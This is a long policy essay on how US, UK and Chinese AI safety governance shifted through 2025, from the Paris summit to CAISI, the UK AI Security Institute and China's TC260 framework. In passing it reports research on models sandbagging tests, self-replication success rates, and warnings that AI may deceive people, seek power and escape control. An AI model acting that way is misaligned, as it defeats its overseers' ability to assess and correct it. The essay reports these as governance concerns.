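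The fullest Chinese discussion of safety came at a side event, a Tony Blair Institute forum where Fu Ying shared a stage with Bengio. Fu is a former vice foreign minister who founded a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. In *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together*, Fu (2025) distinguished the risks of applying AI, such as those in finance or healthcare, from risks that come from the technology's own development, including artificial general intelligence. She said Chinese scientists broadly agreed with their foreign colleagues on these questions. She also considered geopolitical interference a danger and blamed American efforts to block China's technological progress. If countries used advanced AI against each other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

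Fu and Bengio disagreed about open models. Fu argued that openness, despite its risks, helps people find and fix safety flaws, and that the complete opacity of some large companies' models was more worrying. Bengio replied that bad actors could misuse open models, though he accepted that openness makes problems easier to identify. Fu's position seems sincere, but it also suits China, whose leading developers publish their models.

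Fu no longer held government office, so her remarks are better evidence of what well-connected Chinese experts thought than of state policy. Chinese institutions also used the summit to present a new network as their counterpart to the Western safety institutes. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the company commitments made at Seoul. The organisers quietly added them to the official web page just before the summit, according to Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events.

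Geopolitechs also reports that some Chinese attendees were shocked to hear Vance attack European regulation, because they had assumed that America and the EU agreed about AI safety. A few wondered whether the rift might bring China and the EU closer, but most doubted it because the two differ so much in ideology and policy. The delegation believed that the United States had long tried to exclude China from AI governance, notably through the network of safety institutes, and the author expected this to change little under Trump. Some Chinese experts worried that if the exclusion continued, China would feel compelled to build its own system of standards, which would split the world into blocs.

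According to one writer's summary of mostly private conversations, some of the Chinese visitors expected interest in AI safety to cool for a while, until scientists could produce stronger evidence of existential danger. The summary does not suggest that the visitors saw an empty leadership role and hurried to fill it. The delegation kept a low profile.

### Whether Paris was a mistake

The summit dismayed people who worked on frontier risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had "excised" risk rather than just given it a lower priority. Campos and Touzet called the summit a setback for managing AI risk worldwide. In *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, Torchio (2025) asked in her headline whether it was "Au Revoir" to global AI safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". These critics pointed out that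 the heads of leading laboratories expected AI to match or exceed people at most intellectual work within a few years, and that researchers could not yet reliably control such systems. If that was even roughly right, governments had too little time to lose a year.

Others thought the change overdue. Tasioulas and his Oxford colleagues called the statement "a welcome shift away" from rhetoric about existential threats and towards sustainability, human rights, inclusion and the future of work. MacCarthy (2025) also welcomed the change, in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. Critics on this side argue that talk of extinction distracts governments from harms that people already suffer and gives large companies a say in writing the rules. The Oxford scholars were still unhappy with the summit as a whole, and blamed the leading democracies for failing to agree on any common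 approach to regulation.

Part of this dispute is about how likely severe harm is and how soon it might come, which no summit could settle. Another part is the factual question of whether Paris replaced distant dangers with present ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that discussion of current harms was also "notably muted". DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) found that attention had moved almost exclusively to competition, although safety and inclusion remained in the communiqué. The communiqué gives the Oxford reading some support, but the speeches and investment announcements give it much less. For people concerned mainly about bias, privacy or lost jobs, the summit produced a few observatories and no new protections.

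The two camps disagreed less about what to do next than their tone suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against returning the next summit, in India, to Bletchley's goals, because mixing extreme risks with questions of inclusion and growth would serve neither. He wanted a separate, narrower process for the most advanced models, and thought the US government might accept that more readily. Campos and Touzet similarly suggested dividing future summits into two tracks, and a critic of existential-risk rhetoric could accept either plan.

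### What refusing to sign can show

The Paris statement had none of the Seoul ministers' passages on weapons and on models that evade human oversight. Britain and the United States' refusal to sign it is therefore weaker evidence of a retreat from frontier safety than a refusal to sign the Seoul text would have been. Some advocates of frontier safety wanted governments to reject the Paris statement. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Zvi agreed with the British government's objections and quoted a commentator who had argued beforehand that the United States should not sign a text that ignored loss of control and weapons of mass destruction.

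Britain's refusal is therefore ambiguous. Campos and Touzet read it as a possible defence of the Bletchley legacy, since Britain kept funding work on AI risk. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, thought it endangered Britain's "hard-won credibility" on safe AI. Only what Britain did afterwards with its testing institute and promised legislation could favour one reading over the other.

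The American position is clearer, but because of Vance's speech rather than the refusal to sign. He told the other governments explicitly that safety was not his subject and that regulation worried him more, and he would have sent that message even if he had signed. China's signature also does not show that Beijing had adopted AI safety as a priority. The text it endorsed was about access, development and cooperation, which had been China's preferred themes since 2023, and France, Germany and Japan endorsed the same text. The Paris summit is good evidence that the American government had changed its language and that European leaders were changing theirs, but poor evidence that China had changed its position.

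## 2025: what Washington and London dropped and what they kept

By the time Vance spoke in Paris, President Trump had already cancelled the main federal duty on frontier developers. Three days after the summit closed, the British government took the word "safety" out of the name of its testing institute. Both governments kept their testing bodies, even though these moves looked like a retreat from frontier safety. They gave up mainly legal duties on developers that were already in force or had been promised.

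### Trump's two orders

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, in a long list of cancellations, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. This ended the reporting duty on developers of very powerful models, and no other duty replaced it.

Three days later, Trump signed a second order, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Three senior advisers had to review everything that federal agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that hindered the new policy. The text never mentions risks from AI, and the word "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's order.

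The review let officials keep any Biden-era measure that did not obstruct American dominance, and Trump gave national security as one of the purposes of that dominance. Officials justified most of the federal safety work that survived in 2025 on national security grounds.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had tested models only with their developers' agreement, so it is hard to see whom it had limited.

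CAISI kept that way of working. Lutnick told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The Seoul ministers had named two dangers, help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight. Lutnick's list includes the first but not the second. The words "such as" allow for other risks, but he may have chosen "demonstrable" to exclude those he thought speculative. He mentioned "covert, malicious behavior" only as something to look for in adversaries' AI systems.

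CAISI also had to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This duty is in tension with its testing work, because the agency might find a dangerous ability in an American model while arguing abroad against rules for such models.

The testing continued. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) described CAISI as testing the most advanced American and foreign models.

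### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its full AI policy, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. In the introduction, three of Trump's advisers praised him for rescinding Biden's "dangerous actions". On the next page they wrote that the government must "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

Much of what the plan removes has little to do with frontier safety. It calls for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It also tells agencies to look for regulations that hinder AI and to review the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The plan's threat to withhold federal money from states with burdensome AI laws was part of a wider campaign against state regulation.

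Open-weight models are the exception, because people can misuse them without the developer's knowledge. The Biden administration studied their risks at length and decided that restrictions were premature but that the government should keep monitoring them. The Trump plan praises open-weight models and does not discuss their risks. It says that whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer". A developer could therefore publish a model even after a test showed that it helps people make weapons. Biden's order would at least have given the government a right to see the test results.

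What the plan keeps or adds is more substantial than its introduction suggests:

- **Model testing.** CAISI would evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in partnership with their developers. Federal agencies would give priority to hiring leading AI researchers.
- **Biosecurity.** Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The advisers wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".
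- **Research.** The Pentagon's research agency would lead a programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), on systems for controlling AI, and on resistance to deliberate attacks.
- **Incident response.** The government would add AI failures to its existing procedures for cyber emergencies.

The biosecurity measure is the plan's closest thing to a binding safety rule, and it applies to laboratories rather than AI developers. The research programme covers problems that worry people who study how humans could lose control of AI. The advisers did not mention that possibility, and justified the programme on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other settings "where lives are at stake".

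The AI Action Plan was a set of recommendations. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the section on testing frontier models but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Money was a constraint, as CAISI was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

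### Britain's renamed institute

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, presents the change as part of a programme for economic growth and also announces an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and it would work more closely with defence and intelligence bodies.

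Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Kyle (2025) also wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. If his account is right, the renaming removed little from the institute's remit and added crime, much of which can be committed without frontier AI.

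Kyle also kept loss of control on the agenda. He cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and told Parliament that the country must not ignore this. He instructed the institute to test models from any country, open or closed. He probably had Chinese models in mind, since DeepSeek's release had come a month earlier.

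The institute's next move supports Kyle's claim of continuity. On 30 July, a week after Trump's plan came out, it launched a fund of more than £15 million for research on alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend. The fund's partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned that highly capable systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control". No American official said anything similar in the CAISI announcement or the Action Plan.

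*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reported that by December the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and built a benchmark for early signs that a model could copy itself. Its staff were also looking for ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. These tests measure skills that a model would need to escape human control, the danger missing from Lutnick's list, but a high score does not mean that a model would try.

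The institute also had much more money than its American counterpart. The New York Times compared £360 million of British government money with CAISI's $10 million, but the British figure seems to cover several years. The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the newspaper's exchange rate, which is still nearly nine times CAISI's figure. It employs more than 100 technical staff. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, the government has since moved it from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which is closer to the prime minister.

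The government had promised a law on the most powerful models but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. Ritchie and colleagues proposed a flexible regulator to oversee the development of these models. In July 2025, an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" and did not mention the institute, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). This was already the government's policy before ChatGPT was released.

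The institute therefore still depends on developers' goodwill. The New York Times reported that it has no regulatory power and that its researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models. The institute, however, says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both accounts could be accurate if companies share only some of their methods, but outsiders cannot check how much they share. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that pre-release testing had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that existing law already covered many of the images and that talks on further policy were continuing.

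### Abandoned or narrowed?

Some observers thought governments had abandoned safety. Carvao (2025) argued that the American renaming marked a turn from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to putting innovation, speed and competitiveness first. The end of the reporting duty supports this view most strongly, because the duty was a legal obligation and nothing replaced it. CAISI's small budget, its duty to oppose foreign regulation, and American officials' silence about loss of control also support it. So does Britain's failure to pass its promised bill, although Britain was delaying a promise rather than abandoning an existing policy.

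Others thought governments had narrowed safety to security threats and left it to less visible technical bodies. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the American change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". CAISI's continued testing and the Action Plan's sections on weapons and biosecurity support this view. The international network of safety institutes also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

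The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised this narrower focus because it turned the British institute towards the use of frontier AI in defence and national security, where the models' weaknesses could create new dangers. On this view, policies meant to improve security can make people less safe.

The work became less public only in some respects. The British institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, but it also published its first report on two years of testing. Under the American plan, CAISI is to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The plan has no similar provision for publishing CAISI's tests of whether American models can help with weapons.

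British ministers narrowed their stated aims on AI safety, but the institute's research changed less. The United States kept testing for misuse, but it dropped the only requirement that developers report their findings to the government and stopped naming loss of control as a danger. Even the June 2026 order, which CIO Dive called a "striking about-face," let developers decide whether to give the government early access to their models.

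### The American and Chinese plans of July 2025

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in the same month as Trump's plan. Just Security's comparison of the two, *The AI Action Plans*, found that they used very different language to describe similar policies. American officials wrote about dominance and Chinese officials wrote about multilateral cooperation, but both governments wanted to speed up industry's adoption of AI, spread their technology abroad with the help of open models, and manage risks without slowing development.

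Just Security concluded that safety was now a secondary aim for both the US and Chinese governments. The Biden administration had ranked it roughly level with economic opportunity, and Trump demoted it. Chinese officials had started with less to say about frontier risk and were slowly saying more. If Just Security is right, the two governments moved closer together in 2025 but did not trade places.

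Even after its retreat, the Trump administration had a more detailed policy on frontier risk than the one China presented that month. The American plan names particular dangers and assigns agencies to test for them, while the Chinese plan calls in general terms for timely risk assessments and different levels of oversight for different systems.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to China, because the documents had different purposes. The White House was instructing its own agencies, while China released its plan through the World AI Conference in Shanghai as a proposal to other countries. Just Security treats the Chinese plan as a sign of where policy was heading rather than a programme for implementing it. The plan's vagueness about testing is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese regulators were asking of developers at home.

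## 2025: safety language in Chinese official documents and forums

China's delegation said little about safety on the main stage in Paris, but Chinese officials spoke about it repeatedly in 2025. Their language grew stronger over the year, though the most senior officials stayed vague about which dangers worried them. The detailed warnings about weapons and loss of control came from scientists and TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee.

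### The "brakes" remark

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ding oversaw science and technology and was one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body. In his prepared address, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (Ding, 2025), he presented AI as a source of growth and regretted that poorer countries were falling behind, but did not warn about its dangers. According to the state-run newspaper China Daily, he gave a warning afterwards, when Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder, asked about technology. Ding compared AI to a car on an expressway, saying that a driver who is not sure the brakes work will not feel safe pressing the accelerator.

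In Ding's comparison, brakes are there so that a driver can go fast. According to the official summary, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), he went on to say that China was developing AI mainly to change its economy and improve people's lives, and that it already had robust regulations. Nothing in the summary suggests that he wanted AI development to slow down.

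Ding was more pointed about rivalry between countries. He said China would not engage in "excessive international competition" and called disorderly competition a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people neglect. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, no senior Chinese official had used this term about international AI competition before, and government action had tended to follow when officials applied it to financial risks. The warning also served China's interests, because a country facing American export controls on advanced chips has reason to ask for less competition, whatever it thinks about the dangers of AI.

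### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The network that Chinese institutions had presented in Paris was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, drew on dozens of interviews to explain where it came from and what it does. It joins existing institutions together and is not a new agency. Concordia AI lists eight founding members:

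- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation;
- three state-backed laboratories, namely the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- two think tanks under the industry ministry, known as CAICT and CCID.

Several of the people behind CnAISDA had warned about catastrophic risks for years. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, co-wrote an article in Science warning of an irreversible loss of human control. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who debated Bengio in Paris, promoted the association in the press, although its website does not mention her.

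CnAISDA can represent China in meetings with foreign safety institutes, give those institutes a single point of contact, and advise the Chinese government. It does not test models. In a study published in June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research team or budget, and the association's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Britain's institute had a dedicated staff, research team and budget, and tested models itself. Some CnAISDA members run their own tests, including tests of whether a model will help someone make dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work sometimes unclear.

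One purpose of the network structure was to spare the government from choosing among several groups in Beijing and Shanghai that were competing in late 2024 to become China's national institute. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations. But when France and India announced theirs in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced systems might be hard to control, whereas CnAISDA's founders made catastrophic risk a central concern. CnAISDA therefore resembled the original British institute in subject matter more closely than some institutes in democracies did, though it had none of the British institute's capacity to examine a model.

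Its founders also adjusted their message to the audience. The English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order. The launch document, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in both languages, also differs. In the English version, the founders proposed setting "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. In the Chinese version, they proposed early warnings about such systems but didn't mention thresholds. A threshold is a stronger commitment because it requires deciding in advance how much risk is unacceptable.

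Fu said that CnAISDA had government support, but no official confirmed this publicly until July. In September, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new international organisation, which China had since proposed, would replace CnAISDA as Beijing's main vehicle for AI safety diplomacy.

### Xi and the Politburo

The Chinese government and the Party leadership both mentioned AI safety domestically in the weeks after Paris. On 25 February the government published a new national emergency plan that listed AI among the risks officials should monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held a study session on public safety that grouped AI with disaster prevention, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity.

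The Politburo then devoted a whole session to AI on 25 April, for the first time since 2018 and only the second time ever. At these sessions an outside expert gives a lecture and Xi Jinping speaks. The official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), has six paragraphs on Xi's remarks, and one of them is about risk. The others cover subjects such as advanced chips, industrial uses of AI, data, education and help for developing countries.

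In the paragraph on risk, Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities. He asked for faster work on laws and ethical standards, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. He said AI had to be safe, reliable and controllable. He had used the word "controllable" earlier in the speech about chips and basic software, when he was asking for technology that did not depend on foreign suppliers.

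Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Scott Singer called this Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far, and expected new regulation soon. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little the message had changed. Xinhua's summary does not mention large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence, and the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was known for older work on computer vision. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI concluded that Xi had given existing priorities more emphasis without changing their direction. They noted that Chinese leaders had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented", and that such summaries usually give safety only a sentence or two. But the 2018 session had also asked for AI to be safe, reliable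 and controllable, and Xi did not say which risks he meant.

Wagner and Zhou's reading fits what happened next. In September, TC260 published guidelines on emergency response, one of the things Xi had asked for. They classify incidents as content security failures, data security failures or cyberattacks, with four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, companies should monitor their models, prepare response teams and report serious incidents to regulators. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guidelines, but nothing on loss of control. Chinese officials acted on Xi's words, but mainly by extending existing cybersecurity procedures to AI.

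Zheng's lecture to the Politburo may have covered more than Xinhua reported. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that once AI directs its own training, its progress could exceed what people can predict or control. He had not previously spoken in public about frontier risk. The Shanghai speech weakens Toner's inference from the choice of speaker, though it doesn't show what Zheng told the Politburo three months earlier.

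### The 2025 World AI Conference

Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai on 26 July, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), Li said AI must remain a tool that humans control and asked countries to agree on how to balance development and security. Reuters (2025) reported that he also complained that global governance was fragmented and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which officials tentatively planned to base in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) described it as part of an effort to make AI development open, inclusive and equitable.

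*China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025), a report for DW, opens by noting that Li spoke days after Trump had unveiled plans to cut regulation. But Li had said much the same at WAIC in 2024. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, written by staff who heard the 2025 speech, found few changes in China's position on safety, at least in the official summary. The full speech, which covered some subjects in more depth, was never published. The contrast between the two governments was sharper in July 2025 mainly because the American position had changed.

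The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the conference released, contains 13 proposals. Its safety measures are more concrete than Li's reported remarks. They include model-testing platforms whose results several countries would accept, a global system for sharing information about threats, more research on interpretability, and safety guidelines for open-source developers. Shared testing would be useful because governments would not have to trust one another's laboratories. But the plan does not make any government body responsible for carrying out its proposals.

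#### The safety programme

For the first time, the organisers gave AI safety one of the conference's main sessions. CnAISDA ran the three-hour session, titled "Development and Safety". Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the state planning commission, confirmed there that CnAISDA had government support. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could use advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. His warning carries some weight because CAICT tests models, helps write technical standards and advises the government.

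CAICT and CnAISDA also presented a new version of the safety pledge that Chinese companies had made in December 2024. Five companies joined the original 17. The signatories now promised to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to assess misuse of AI in high-risk settings, without specifying the risks or settings. CAICT published summaries of 43 ways companies were carrying out the pledge. According to Concordia AI, the summaries were too general to show what any one company was doing.

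Scientists were much more explicit. Just before the conference, Yao, Xue, Fu, Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton signed a statement, the Shanghai Consensus. They warned that future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control", and asked governments to agree on limits to AI behaviour that outsiders could verify. Hinton also met Shanghai's Party secretary, who is a Politburo member, and a vice-minister of science. He told the ministry's officials that AI must remain under human control. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, with Concordia AI, published a study of 18 models and a framework for managing severe risks.

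These additions made safety more prominent, but the programme as a whole changed less. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance among more than 100 smaller events, up from 15 the year before. It hosted one of the safety forums, so it had no motive to play down the subject. Ministers from more than 30 countries and international organisations also met, and the official summary of their meeting emphasised unequal access to AI rather than risk.

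Leading American developers had little visible role in Shanghai. Concordia AI does not describe any speaker at the main sessions as representing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Most speakers from the United States were academics, such as Stuart Russell, or former executives, such as Eric Schmidt of Google and Craig Mundie of Microsoft. The closest link was David Patterson, a Turing Award winner and Google engineer who took part in the safety session. Dan Hendrycks, who runs a safety organisation and advised Elon Musk's xAI, signed the Shanghai Consensus. Other employees of American developers may have attended without speaking. But the developers of many of the most capable models made no public commitments in Shanghai, which limited what a discussion of shared testing could achieve.

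### Framework 2.0

TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025, together with China's computer emergency response centre. The CAC guided the work. Universities, laboratories and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed. The drafters sorted nearly thirty risks into three classes:

- **Inherent risks** come from the technology itself, such as biased training data or decisions that nobody can explain.
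- **Application risks** come from its use, such as deepfakes, fraud or help with weapons.
- **Derivative risks** are wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs, heavy use of electricity and water, or students who stop thinking for themselves.

*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, identifies the third class of risks as new, although some of its contents are older. Version 1.0 had a vague sentence about AI changing attitudes to employment. Version 2.0 says directly that labour is losing value relative to capital, technology and data, and that demand for traditional work is falling.

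#### Weapons, open models and loss of control

The treatment of severe risks also builds on version 1.0, which already mentioned weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that compete with people for control. TC260 added an explanation of how these harms might occur and what developers could do about them.

According to the framework, developers train models on broad collections of text, which may contain basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and some systems can also search for documents while answering a question. Terrorists could combine the model's knowledge with document search to learn how to design or make a weapon, according to a passage quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). The framework proposes keeping sensitive material out of the training data.

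The section on open-weight models is the most significant addition. The government had generally supported such models, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their dangers. TC260 warned that a flaw in an open-weight model can spread to every product that other developers build on it, and that criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. It proposed only better assessment of how flaws spread, which would do nothing to stop criminals. Sheehan and Singer found the proposal "unsatisfying". American policy was moving in the opposite direction, since the White House plan of July had praised open-weight models without discussing their risks.

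On loss of control, TC260 repeated its warning that AI might copy itself and seek power, and wrote that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In a new appendix, it listed human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI and said that people must keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, it suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control". But a developer cannot switch off copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, so this safeguard would fail in the cases that the section on open models describes.

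Even so, this is some of the best evidence from 2025 for the weak form of the reversal claim. In June, the American commerce secretary described CAISI's work without naming loss of control as a danger. Three months later, a committee under China's main AI regulator listed human control first among its principles. But Britain's institute was still working on loss of control, so the reversal was between China and the United States rather than between China and the West.

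#### Grading and legal status

Version 2.0 also introduces a method for grading risks. A regulator would consider how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it, and then assign one of five levels, from low to extremely serious. A model would receive a low grade for recommending films, but might receive a much higher one if a power company used it to run the grid. The method is sensible for hospitals, banks and other sectors with their own regulators, whom the drafters invited to adapt it. It suits frontier risk less well because two of the three factors depend on how people use a system, so a very capable model that a laboratory has not yet released could receive a low grade on both. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had agreed to set thresholds for severe risk that would also apply before deployment.

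The framework imposes no legal duties. The CAC calls it a "technical document" in its announcement, which Geopolitechs translated. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency, NIST, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. They have some evidence for this. Within four months of publishing version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading.

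However, the standards China had finished by then covered labels for AI-made content, which fit the government's long-standing concern with controlling information. Their completion is weak evidence of how quickly TC260 would produce a standard on biological weapons or self-replication. TC260's January plan had proposed a guide to building safeguards against loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it. By September 2026 TC260 had moved on to version 3.0 of the framework, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered that month.

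### Foreign and domestic audiences

A sceptic can object that Chinese officials talked about safety in 2025 to impress foreigners when Washington had given them an opportunity. If so, one would expect their warnings to be stronger in texts for foreign readers than in what they told Chinese officials and companies.

Several of the texts were addressed to an international audience. Ding was speaking in Davos, the Global AI Governance Action Plan consists of proposals to other countries, and CnAISDA's website seems to exist only in English. The government's annual work report in March, one of its most important statements of domestic priorities, did not address AI safety. One of the report's drafters discussed the subject at a press conference, but in the context of international governance.

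Other texts mainly addressed a domestic audience. The emergency plan gave instructions to Chinese officials, and Xi was speaking to the Politburo in April, although the Party knew that foreigners would read the published summary. Framework 2.0 matters most because it contains the most detailed warnings. It has an official English translation, and TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) listed consensus among governments, international organisations and companies among its aims. But Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 mainly addresses Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. TC260 released it at a national cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, and version 1.0 had already led to domestic standards.

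At the United Nations, China instead promoted a plan to help other countries adopt AI. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, also told the Security Council on 24 September that AI must stay under human control and that countries should stop terrorists from misusing it. Concordia AI reports that the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same meeting that the United States would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI. Ma's short warning was less specific than what TC260 had told Chinese companies nine days earlier. The objection therefore explains Davos and much of the Shanghai conference well, but not the whole year.

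The evidence that severe risks ranked high among Beijing's concerns is weaker. Tsinghua CISS, the centre Fu founded, reported in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) that Chinese writing on AI had no established definition of "loss of control". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank later accepted that loss of control was a real danger but gave it medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Sheehan and Singer judged in October that China still gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

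## China's AI Plus plan and the priority on adoption

On 26 August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, published AI Plus, its main policy on AI in the domestic economy. This was a month after Li Qiang's speech in Shanghai and three weeks before TC260 released Framework 2.0. The policy aims to get people, companies and government offices to use AI almost everywhere, which supports Sheehan and Singer's judgement that Chinese leaders still gave development more weight than risk. An obvious argument against the reversal claim is that a government so intent on adoption cannot have put safety first.

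### What the State Council asked for

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) is a set of instructions, formally called opinions, to every ministry and provincial government. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it into English. It covers six areas:

- science and technology, including large models built for research;
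- industry, from factory design and crop breeding to finance and law;
- consumption, including AI phones, connected cars, home robots and companion apps;
- people's livelihoods, such as virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis and care for the elderly;
- governance, including government paperwork, disaster prevention, public security and the monitoring of online information;
- global cooperation, with open-source technology, help for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations.

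The State Council set targets for the "penetration rate" of new smart terminals and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Smart terminals are devices with AI built in, such as phones, cars, robots and watches. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, often with access to other software.

The State Council did not define the rate. It could be the share of people who own such a device, the share of companies that use an agent, or the share of new products that contain AI. Under some definitions, China could make most of the progress toward the target just through people replacing their old phones. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the target as integrating AI into 90 per cent of China's economy, which goes well beyond the text.

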